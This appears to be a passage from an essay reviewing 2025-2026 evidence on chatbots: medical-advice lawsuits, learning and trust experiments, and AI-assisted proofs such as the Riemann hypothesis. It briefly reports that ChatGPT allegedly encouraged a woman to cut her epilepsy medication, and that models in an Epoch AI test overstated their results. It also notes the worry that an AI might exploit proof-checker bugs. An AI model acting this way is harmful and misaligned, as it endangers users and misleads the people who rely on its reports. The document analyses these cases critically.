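Trials with a few thousand people can miss rare disasters, which usually come to light through the courts or medical journals. In October 2026 the family of a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle sued OpenAI over her death from a seizure, alleging that ChatGPT coached her in lowering the dose of her epilepsy medication (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*). When she asked whether she could cut her pills without telling her doctor, ChatGPT reportedly answered that she "absolutely" could. In another suit, a man alleges that ChatGPT gave him bad medical advice, according to the title of a video on the page of CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*

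These allegations give only one side's account. To win in court, a family may have to show that the advice caused the death, which is difficult when the person was already seriously ill. But a court can examine the whole conversation, which few researchers get to do.

By 2025 the woman in Seattle was reportedly sending ChatGPT more than 1,500 messages a week, nearly 60 times the average, and she described it as a friend. The UK trial tested one 20-minute conversation with extra safety checks, so its reassuring results provide little evidence about someone in her position.

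In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth retells the case of a 60-year-old who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, and he ate sodium bromide instead of salt for three months. He became paranoid, began to hallucinate and spent three weeks in hospital. The bromide level in his blood was more than 200 times the normal limit. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the mistake.

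A case like this shows that a certain kind of harm can happen, and sometimes how. The man had studied nutrition and treated the diet as an experiment. The chatbot gave an answer that may have made sense in chemistry, and he applied it to food. Developers can test for that error and fix it. But one case can't show how common such harm is, or whether chatbots cause more of it than search engines and bad advice from friends. OpenAI says about 230 million people discuss their health with ChatGPT every week. If the advice seriously harmed one in a million of them, there would be 230 new cases a week. Lawsuits also wouldn't reveal the cases where chatbots helped, since a person who gets to hospital in time because of a chatbot's advice has no reason to sue.

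## Effects on learning and thinking among ordinary users

In experiments, students who used chatbots to understand new material sometimes learned more, while those who had a chatbot do the work often did better at the time but worse once they no longer had it. People also accepted many wrong answers when they couldn't quickly check them. The experiments lasted from a few minutes to a few months, so they can't show the effects of years of use.

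### Practical questions and inquiry

Practical questions can still involve learning and reasoning. About a tenth of the ChatGPT messages in the 2025 paper by OpenAI's economists were requests for tutoring, which the paper classes as practical guidance. Asking for advice can also be part of reasoning. A woman choosing between two jobs might ask a chatbot what she has overlooked, learn that one pension is much worse, and reconsider how much security matters to her.

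The opposing view is that looking up a fact or finishing homework isn't inquiry, even when the subject is calculus or the French Revolution. Requests for tutoring rise and fall with the school year, so much of this use is probably assigned coursework. But students can think hard about a question their teacher chose, and many people first become curious about a subject because they have to study it.

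Researchers can't tell from the text of a message whether the user learned anything. Two students may both ask why the answer to a problem is 12. One reads the explanation and solves the next problem alone, while the other copies it out and forgets it. A classifier would give both messages the same label. To tell the students apart, researchers have to test what each can do without the chatbot.

### A trial in a Turkish high school

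*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* describes such a test, which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran at a large high school in Turkey in the fall of 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty math classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

In each session, students first practised material their teachers had already covered. Some had only their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a program much like ChatGPT that would give them answers. The rest had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but included input from teachers and guided students with hints, according to Knowledge at Wharton. All the students then took an exam without a chatbot. The table compares those who had a chatbot with those who had only textbooks and notes.

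| Program | Practice, with the chatbot | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

Suppose students with only textbooks averaged 30 points out of 100 in practice and 50 in the exam. Students with GPT Base would then have averaged about 44 in practice and 42 in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that GPT Base was helping.

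Bastani and colleagues think students relied on GPT Base to get through the practice problems, and so did not learn to solve them on their own.

The trial doesn't isolate the effect of giving hints instead of answers, although people often cite it as evidence that chatbots should do this. GPT Tutor also had guidance from teachers, which may have made its help more accurate or relevant. GPT Tutor prevented most of the harm, but its users had no clear advantage in the exam despite far better practice scores.

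### What other learning studies found

The Turkish trial is one of 52 studies in a review that Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford updated in November 2026. They had collected 1,686 papers on AI in education, but only these 52 met their standard for testing cause and effect. Many of the others, such as descriptive studies and reviews, were not designed to test it. Of the 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 reported randomised trials or studies of similar design, and 32 of those met the standard. A language model did the first round of screening and may have missed some good studies.

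The review distinguishes using AI to produce work from using it to support learning. Having AI produce work can reduce what students learn. In one study, Brazilian undergraduates prepared a presentation faster with AI but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In another, Canadian beginner programmers who had AI write complete programs did well on the task but understood little of the code.

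Results were better, though mixed, when students used AI to understand something. American college students who learned unfamiliar material with general-purpose chatbots did better on later tests taken without AI. In some American studies, the gains were still there three days to a week later. Other studies found that AI tutors and hint systems taught students no more than ordinary materials did.

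In a study by Cao and colleagues, however, college students whose chatbots immediately gave the correct answer with an explanation did better than those whose chatbots first offered encouragement and hints. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the Turkish students were younger and GPT Tutor's hints drew on guidance from their teachers. A student who reads a good explanation closely may learn more from it than from a vague hint.

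Students often enjoyed AI tools more even when they didn't learn more from them, so whether students feel well taught is a poor sign of how much they have learned.

Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether gains last for months or years. Most of the newer studies took place in colleges rather than schools, so they provide little evidence about younger children.

### Homework after ChatGPT

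Trials show what students do with a chatbot that researchers give them, but not what they do at home. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), by Rismanchian and colleagues, studies ordinary use through the records of an online math platform. The data cover 3.2 million interactions over ten years, according to *PAUSE* (2026), a paper on a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI.

Students could enter text problems into ChatGPT more easily than problems based on graphs. After ChatGPT's release, they spent less time on text problems than on graph problems. They also did worse on text problems, relative to graph problems, in supervised tests where AI was harder to use.

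This comparison is useful because many other explanations, such as less motivated students or a changed school timetable, should affect both kinds of problem. The evidence is indirect, though, because the platform had no data on who was using ChatGPT. Newer chatbots can also read pictures. If students now photograph the graphs too, the gap between the two kinds of problem could shrink even as students rely on AI more.

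### Your Brain on ChatGPT

The most widely discussed study of chatbots and thinking involved only 54 people. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) asked students from universities around Boston to write short essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, while caps recorded the electrical activity in their brains (EEG). Each student wrote three essays over several months, under the same condition each time. Eighteen then returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it.

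The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, meaning that activity in different parts of the brain was least coordinated. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them minutes later. When they wrote unaided in the fourth session, their connectivity rose but stayed below the level the unaided writers had reached by their third essay. The paper calls the suspected harm from relying on AI "cognitive debt".

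Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that a study with this design would need about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also object that some comparisons of essay topics rested on only two to four essays per group. The original study included a large number of statistical tests without fully explaining how it corrected for them, so some of the differences in brain activity could be due to chance.

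The fourth session is especially hard to interpret because students wrote about a topic they had already covered. The former ChatGPT users may have put in less effort because the topic was familiar, and no group repeated a topic with the same tool for comparison. Weak connectivity also doesn't necessarily indicate poor thinking. Kosmyna told Scientific American, in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, that more connectivity can come from deeper engagement or from inefficient thinking. She also said the study did not show "dumbness in the brain".

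The ChatGPT users probably had trouble quoting their own essays because they had copied so much of the text. Kosmyna and colleagues report that by the third session these users were mostly copying and pasting, and people rarely remember sentences they didn't write. Students who used a search engine quoted their essays about as well as those who used nothing, so using a tool wasn't enough to cause the problem. These results support Marche's worry about essays, but they don't show that ChatGPT damages the brain.

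### Performance after the chatbot is gone

Much larger experiments have since tested what people can do after a chatbot is taken away. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues recruited 1,222 American adults for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading. They randomly gave some people access to GPT-5, which already had the solutions to the fraction problems, so a person could type "answer?" and get the right one. After 10 to 15 minutes the researchers removed GPT-5 without warning, and everyone got three more problems to work on alone. The table shows the results for those three problems.

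| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The improved fractions experiment is the most reliable. In the first version, the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. People with GPT-5 could pass that check without knowing how to do fractions, so weaker participants were more likely to remain in the AI group. In the improved version, the researchers tested everyone before the chatbot appeared. The gap in problems solved then shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

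How well people later solved problems without GPT-5 seemed to depend on how they had used it. In the improved experiment, 61% of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and this group later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% for people who never had a chatbot. But people chose how to use GPT-5. Those who said they had ignored it solved 89%, well above the figure for people who never had a chatbot, which suggests that they were more able or more determined to begin with. Similar differences may explain some of the apparent benefit of asking for hints.

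The most likely explanation for the overall result is that people who copied answers missed out on practice, rather than losing a skill they already had. Some may also have been annoyed when the help was taken away. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted until the next day.

Performing worse without a tool may not matter much if people nearly always have it. Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing a mental task to a tool, such as writing a shopping list instead of memorising it. Few people regret that they no longer remember telephone numbers. Losing a skill matters more when people need it to learn something else, as they need fractions for algebra, or to notice when the tool is wrong.

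*Faster Completion, Less Learning* argues that chatbots differ from calculators and search engines because people can hand over the reasoning itself. A person comparing two loans with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, while a person who asks a chatbot which loan to take may not. The difference is one of degree, however, as Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people who relied on simpler tools to remember things also did worse without them.

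### Accepting wrong answers

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a chatbot's answer with little scrutiny. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), they tested this on 1,372 people using questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In an invented example, a notebook and a pen cost $11 together, and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen. Many people say the pen costs $1, but it costs 50 cents. Participants could consult an AI that the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some questions and wrong on others.

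People accepted faulty AI answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* gives the acceptance rate as 80%. By either figure, people usually accepted errors they could have found by checking the arithmetic. Those who trusted AI more, enjoyed thinking less or scored lower on reasoning ability were the most likely to accept them.

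Access to a chatbot can also make people less willing to admit they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, because the model used almost always got these wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. These are the results from the second study, for participants who earned nothing extra for correct answers.

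| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence | 30 | 76 |

People who could consult the AI were much more confident but gave correct answers only about a third as often as people who couldn't. Paying them 10 cents for each correct answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one made them consult it less and raised their accuracy to 17%. In another experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, much like the summaries above search results, and the share of questions people declined to answer still fell from 35% to 1%.

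Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible reliance can't explain this because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Chatbots answer most ordinary factual questions correctly, and three stronger models the researchers tried often answered all but the hardest film question correctly. Trusting the AI may therefore have been a reasonable habit in an unusual situation. The rise in confidence is more worrying, because people who feel sure have less reason to check.

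The best protection seems to be finding out quickly when a chatbot is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the early conversations, it was always right for some participants and always wrong for others.

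When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48% of the time. They could not tell from the conversation alone which model they were using.

Feedback didn't fully protect people when they were unsure. In the first experiment, after the unhelpful model had been wrong four times in a row, 61% of participants still accepted its answer to a final question. The researchers had picked questions on which people had little confidence, and estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. The instructions had warned everyone that the adviser might be wrong.

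This was a harsh test, since everyday chatbots aren't normally told to argue for falsehoods. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues found that people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, so the comparison doesn't show that people trust chatbots more than experts such as doctors or teachers.

These results suggest that Kissinger's fear of obedience is most justified where people learn late, or never, whether a chatbot's advice was right. Someone who follows its advice on pensions may wait twenty years to see the result and, if it is bad, still can't be sure that the advice was to blame.

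### Checking answers about politics

Answers to political questions are often hard to check quickly, and many such questions are never settled. They are also useful for studying whether users defer to chatbots, because people have political opinions of their own. *The elusive verification*, a working paper published by Rutgers University in October 2026, examined how its panel responded to ChatGPT's political answers. Users reacted to an answer in only 19% of political conversations. Only 0.22% of these conversations included a request for evidence, and in 0.36% the user cited something from outside the chat, such as a news article.

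If the paper covers all of the panel's roughly 265,000 political conversations, people asked for evidence in fewer than 600 of them and brought in a source in about 950. In 80% of the cases where they disputed an answer, they asserted a view they already held.

People rarely questioned ChatGPT in the way Kissinger and his co-authors hoped teachers would encourage. Users who disputed its answers trusted their own opinions over the chatbot's, which doesn't look like obedience. But someone who says ChatGPT is wrong about immigration, without asking why it gave that answer, hasn't learned much from it.

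Users who don't question a chatbot's answer don't necessarily believe it. Someone who asks about a tax deadline may check the tax office's website, click on a link in the reply, or decide the answer is nonsense and close the window, and none of these actions produces a message in the conversation. For personal matters such as taxes and benefits, which make up about half of these conversations, it also makes more sense to check with the responsible office than to ask a chatbot for more evidence.

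The Rutgers figures also include no comparison with other sources, so it is hard to tell how much the behavior is specific to chatbots. Newspaper readers seldom write to the editor to ask for evidence, and people may not question a well-informed friend much more often than they question ChatGPT.

Surveys suggest that people do some checking outside the chat. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 58.5% of respondents said they verified AI-generated information for their own use, and 52.2% said they did so before passing it on. But they did not check consistently, and they were only moderately satisfied with their ability to judge the answers. Some of the people in KFF's survey who saw a doctor after asking AI about their health must also have been checking its answers. To measure checking properly, researchers would need people's permission to record what they read and do after they leave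 the chat.

Experiments show that a chatbot's political answers change people's minds. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports two experiments in which 705 Americans discussed news headlines with chatbots. They came to trust false headlines less and true ones more, largely regardless of whether the chatbot shared their politics. However, they also changed their judgments when the chatbot's verdict was incorrect or inconclusive.

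Because chatbots are right more often than not, people can still end up better informed. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 people in Britain, in which those who talked to a chatbot about political issues gained about as much knowledge as those who searched the internet themselves. Outside the trials, a survey for the same paper found that about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 election.

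Carnegie Endowment (2026) mentions research suggesting that people gain shallower knowledge from chatbot summaries than from web searches. Someone who reads three articles to answer a question has to compare them and decide which to believe. A chatbot saves time by doing that comparison for them, but they then miss the part of the task that most resembles inquiry.

### Whether writing and ideas become more alike

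A chatbot could also change thinking by giving many people similar suggestions. Farrell and colleagues worried that large models might make culture more uniform, and a few experiments support this concern. In the MIT study, essays by students who used no tools differed much more from one another than essays by ChatGPT users did. By the third session, the ChatGPT users' essays were nearly the same as ChatGPT's standard answer to the same question. When these users later wrote without ChatGPT, they still used some of its typical vocabulary.

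But essays by students in the same study who used a search engine were also much alike. Their essays on philanthropy often mentioned homelessness, probably because prominent search results did. The small sample is a problem here too, especially for comparisons between essays on a single topic.

*PAUSE* describes similar findings from other kinds of work. Novice designers who used Midjourney, an AI image generator, produced less varied designs than those who used an ordinary image search or no aid, and often copied details from the AI's pictures. In another study, email replies drafted by AI were more polished and more uniformly positive, but recipients who suspected AI was involved trusted the sender less.

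AI can improve each person's work while making everyone's work more alike. Liu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found both effects in creative writing. Similarly, if a thousand people ask a chatbot for a joke to put in a colleague's retirement card, most may get a better joke than they would have thought of, but many of the jokes will be similar. The retiring colleagues won't notice, because each sees only one card. The loss of variety would be more serious if a thousand people trying to solve the same problem all started from the same idea.

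These studies compare essays, designs and emails from particular tasks. They don't show whether people's opinions, or the ideas they have when they aren't using a chatbot, are becoming more alike. Researchers would need to follow the same people for years and compare light users with heavy ones to find out. They would also have to separate the effect of chatbots from that of search engines and social media, which already show many people the same things.

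## Mathematical and scientific discovery with AI

AI has already sped up discovery in mathematics, as predicted. In November 2026 alone, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, settle a long-standing question about quantum computers, and find the exact limit on how efficiently computers can multiply large grids of numbers. Counts of what the public asks ChatGPT don't reflect this work.

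### Why volume does not measure importance

Early printers sold far more almanacs than works of astronomy. The first edition of Copernicus's book on planetary motion ran to only a few hundred copies, but it reached astronomers who could build on it. Counting printed pages in 1543 would have been a good way to learn what readers wanted, but it would have given almost no indication of which book would matter most.

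Discoveries also need far fewer messages than everyday advice does. If a million people want ideas for dinner, a chatbot has to answer a million times, but a theorem needs only one proof, which everyone can then use. If 1,000 researchers each sent a chatbot 1,000 messages a day, they would send seven million a week. That is 0.04% of the 18 billion that ChatGPT users were sending weekly in July 2025, and less than a twentieth of the share that went to recipes.

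These researchers might not appear in the figures at all. OpenAI's consumer data leave out company accounts and Codex, which is one reason technical requests seem to have fallen. The data also can't include work that people do with Anthropic's models or inside OpenAI, and all three November proofs came from one of these two sources.

The case that AI-assisted discovery is important has to rest on what the researchers found. Rarity alone doesn't make a use important, since requests for tarot readings are also rare. For other predictions, the number of users matters. A habit of deferring to chatbots, for example, would change society only if many people had it.

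### A limit on quantum computers

Quantum computers can solve some problems with far fewer looks at the data than ordinary computers need, but the known examples depend on data with a special pattern. Computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture that implies this advantage mostly disappears without such a pattern. If it is correct, an ordinary computer may need more looks than a quantum one to answer yes-or-no questions about random data, but usually not exponentially more.

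According to the conjecture, if a quantum computer looks at the data only a few times and its answer varies with the data, then at least one bit (a single 0 or 1) must have a noticeable effect on the answer. An ordinary computer could then look at that bit, move on to the next influential one, and continue until the answer is nearly certain.

The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture in early November. Its research system, which used an Anthropic model not available to the public, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026). The proof passed a check in Lean, a program that tests whether each step follows logically from definitions and earlier results. Such a check is much stricter than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing,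 as the mathematician Kit Yates points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026).

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number *x* has a chance of 1/ln(*x*) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. The hypothesis is that the difference between the true number of primes up to *n* and the number this rule predicts never grows much faster than the square root of *n*. For example, there are 78,498 primes below one million, and the rule predicts about 130 more, a difference smaller than the square root of one million, which is 1,000.

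Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20. He had used an internal AI model, according to *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026). The work took months, and *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) stresses that the AI needed extensive guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. AI doesn't always need that much guidance. OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt, according to a news report summarized in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

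Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code runs without errors and proves this exact statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof.

Several checkers are necessary because a bug in one could let a false proof through. AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of finding a real proof. Breitner writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI try this unless someone asked it to. He had just created a checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept false proofs, and this checker accepted Alpöge's code.

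### Multiplying matrices

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and chatbots multiply matrices constantly to produce their replies. The method taught in schools takes eight times as long when the width and height of both grids double. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large grid can be split repeatedly into four smaller ones, so his method takes only about seven times as long with each doubling.

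Mathematicians describe this growth with an exponent. The school method takes about *n*³ steps for an *n*-by-*n* grid, and Strassen's takes about *n*^2.81. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2, which would mean about four times as many steps each time *n* doubles. OpenAI proved that it is exactly 9/4, so for very large grids each doubling takes about 4.8 times as many steps, and no method can improve on that rate.

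The proof has two halves. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI published the faster method in October and said it came from an unnamed internal model. The proof that nothing faster is possible followed on November 24, in a 111-page paper described in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). The paper came with a Lean proof of the exponent, though not of everything else in it. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that outsiders rebuilt the Lean proof from scratch and that two separate checkers accepted it.

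This may not make chatbots faster. The exponent describes how the work grows as the grids get larger, and a method with a lower exponent can still be slower at the sizes people use.

### Knowledge with and without understanding

Kissinger and his co-authors expected AI to add to human knowledge but not to understanding. The quantum result is a clear exception. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026), Aaronson reports that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it.

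Nobody can see exactly how the model came up with the proof, but human mathematicians often can't say where their ideas came from either. The experts didn't need to know, because a proof contains the reasons its result is true. The predicted shape of a protein, one of the essay's examples, doesn't come with reasons. Mathematics may therefore be where human understanding can most easily catch up with AI.

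Mathematicians knew within a day that the AI proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was correct, but they couldn't yet explain why it worked. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker went through the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. Aaronson expects people to need years to distill the ideas. Alpöge released no readable paper. He joked that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then said the real length was about 60,000, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026).

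Anyone can inspect any line of the code, but its length is the obstacle. Mathematicians made it much shorter within two weeks. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives the dates and details of the first three versions in this table. Holtz (2026) wrote the last version, in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*.

| Version | Date | Form | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
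| Alpöge's original | November 20 | 17 million lines of Lean | Nothing |
| Rubinstein's guide | November 22 | 265 pages for human readers | Proofs of 13 hypotheses |
| Luke Sernau's rewrite | November 25 | 76,000 lines of Lean | Nothing |
| Holtz's derivation | December 2 | Short paper for human readers | Proof of one bound |

The complete versions are still in code, and the versions for human readers have gaps. A 76,000-line proof is far too long for most people to follow. But mathematicians clearly want to know why the hypothesis is true, and AI is helping them with the explanation too. Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic used Claude for their rewrite, and Rubinstein wrote his guide with help from three companies' models.

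The matrix result falls between the other two. Outside researchers have proved again that the faster method works, which suggests that people understand that half of the result, although an AI could have done much of the work of proving it. The proof that nothing faster is possible was less than two weeks old in early December, and Go Check Yourself still listed human review of it as open.

A readable paper doesn't guarantee understanding either. Torres's guide includes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The paper shows that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, so someone who studies the written proof is learning an argument that Lean never checked.

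So the essay was right that AI can provide knowledge before understanding, but wrong to suggest that understanding won't follow. It is harder to say how often it will follow. Experts may work hard to understand the Riemann proof because it is famous, but may never get round to most of the 377 results OpenAI released in a single month.

### Whether AI brought the discoveries forward

AI sped up these discoveries only if people would otherwise have made them much later. There is strong evidence that this is true of the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that forecasters still expected a solution in 2035 a week before the proof. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, said on a podcast in October that AI still couldn't make progress on the problem, and suggested that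 people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later, as Zador notes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*.

Those dates were guesses, but they presumably allowed for help from AI, so people working alone might have taken even longer. The main evidence against this is a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who worked without AI. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted it on the same day as Alpöge's proof, and within hours readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft.

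AI may have made this discovery without a new kind of thinking. Zador writes that mathematicians have so far found nothing in the proof that required inventing a new branch of mathematics, and he compares the approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess by searching through more moves than any person could. This fits the view of Farrell and colleagues that large models recombine what people have written. But if recombining existing mathematics is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it is much more powerful than their comparison with summaries suggests.

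Faster answers could also slow later work. Mathematicians value hard problems partly for the methods they invent while working on them. In September, Tao (2026) warned that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He added that a solution would not radically change weather forecasting, because engineers and scientists already know from experience how well their computer models of fluids work. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess and Go. Mathematics might be about to be solved if it were only a list of open questions. On Tao's view, it would lose much of its value if people got the answers without the methods.

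### From proofs to science and public thought

AI has been less successful at research that a computer can't check as easily. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

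One likely reason for the difference is that Lean can reject a faulty proof automatically, while researchers have to test a training method through expensive experiments that may not give a clear answer. They also have no equivalent of Lean to catch an exaggerated report. Medicine is slower still, because patients have to take a drug before anyone can know whether it works. The proofs are therefore good evidence for the forecast about mathematics, but not for Gates's prediction that AI would dramatically speed up medical research.

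These discoveries are weaker evidence of a change in how the public thinks. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear about the Riemann proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Most other people had no opinion about prime numbers for the proof to change. Someone who reads in the news that the hypothesis is true learns a fact, but not a new way of reasoning. Even Aaronson, who writes about AI with both wonder and terror, recalls that when he told his wife many clever people expected the end of the known world within 18 months, she replied that the couple should still fix the leak in their house.

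The proof could still affect people who never try to follow it. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) predicts that we will remember it as the moment we realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. If many people come to believe that, they may think differently about human reason and perhaps become more willing to accept what a chatbot tells them about a pension or a rash. It would be a mistake to take success at proofs, which computers can check, as a sign that chatbots are equally reliable on questions where nobody has checked the answer.
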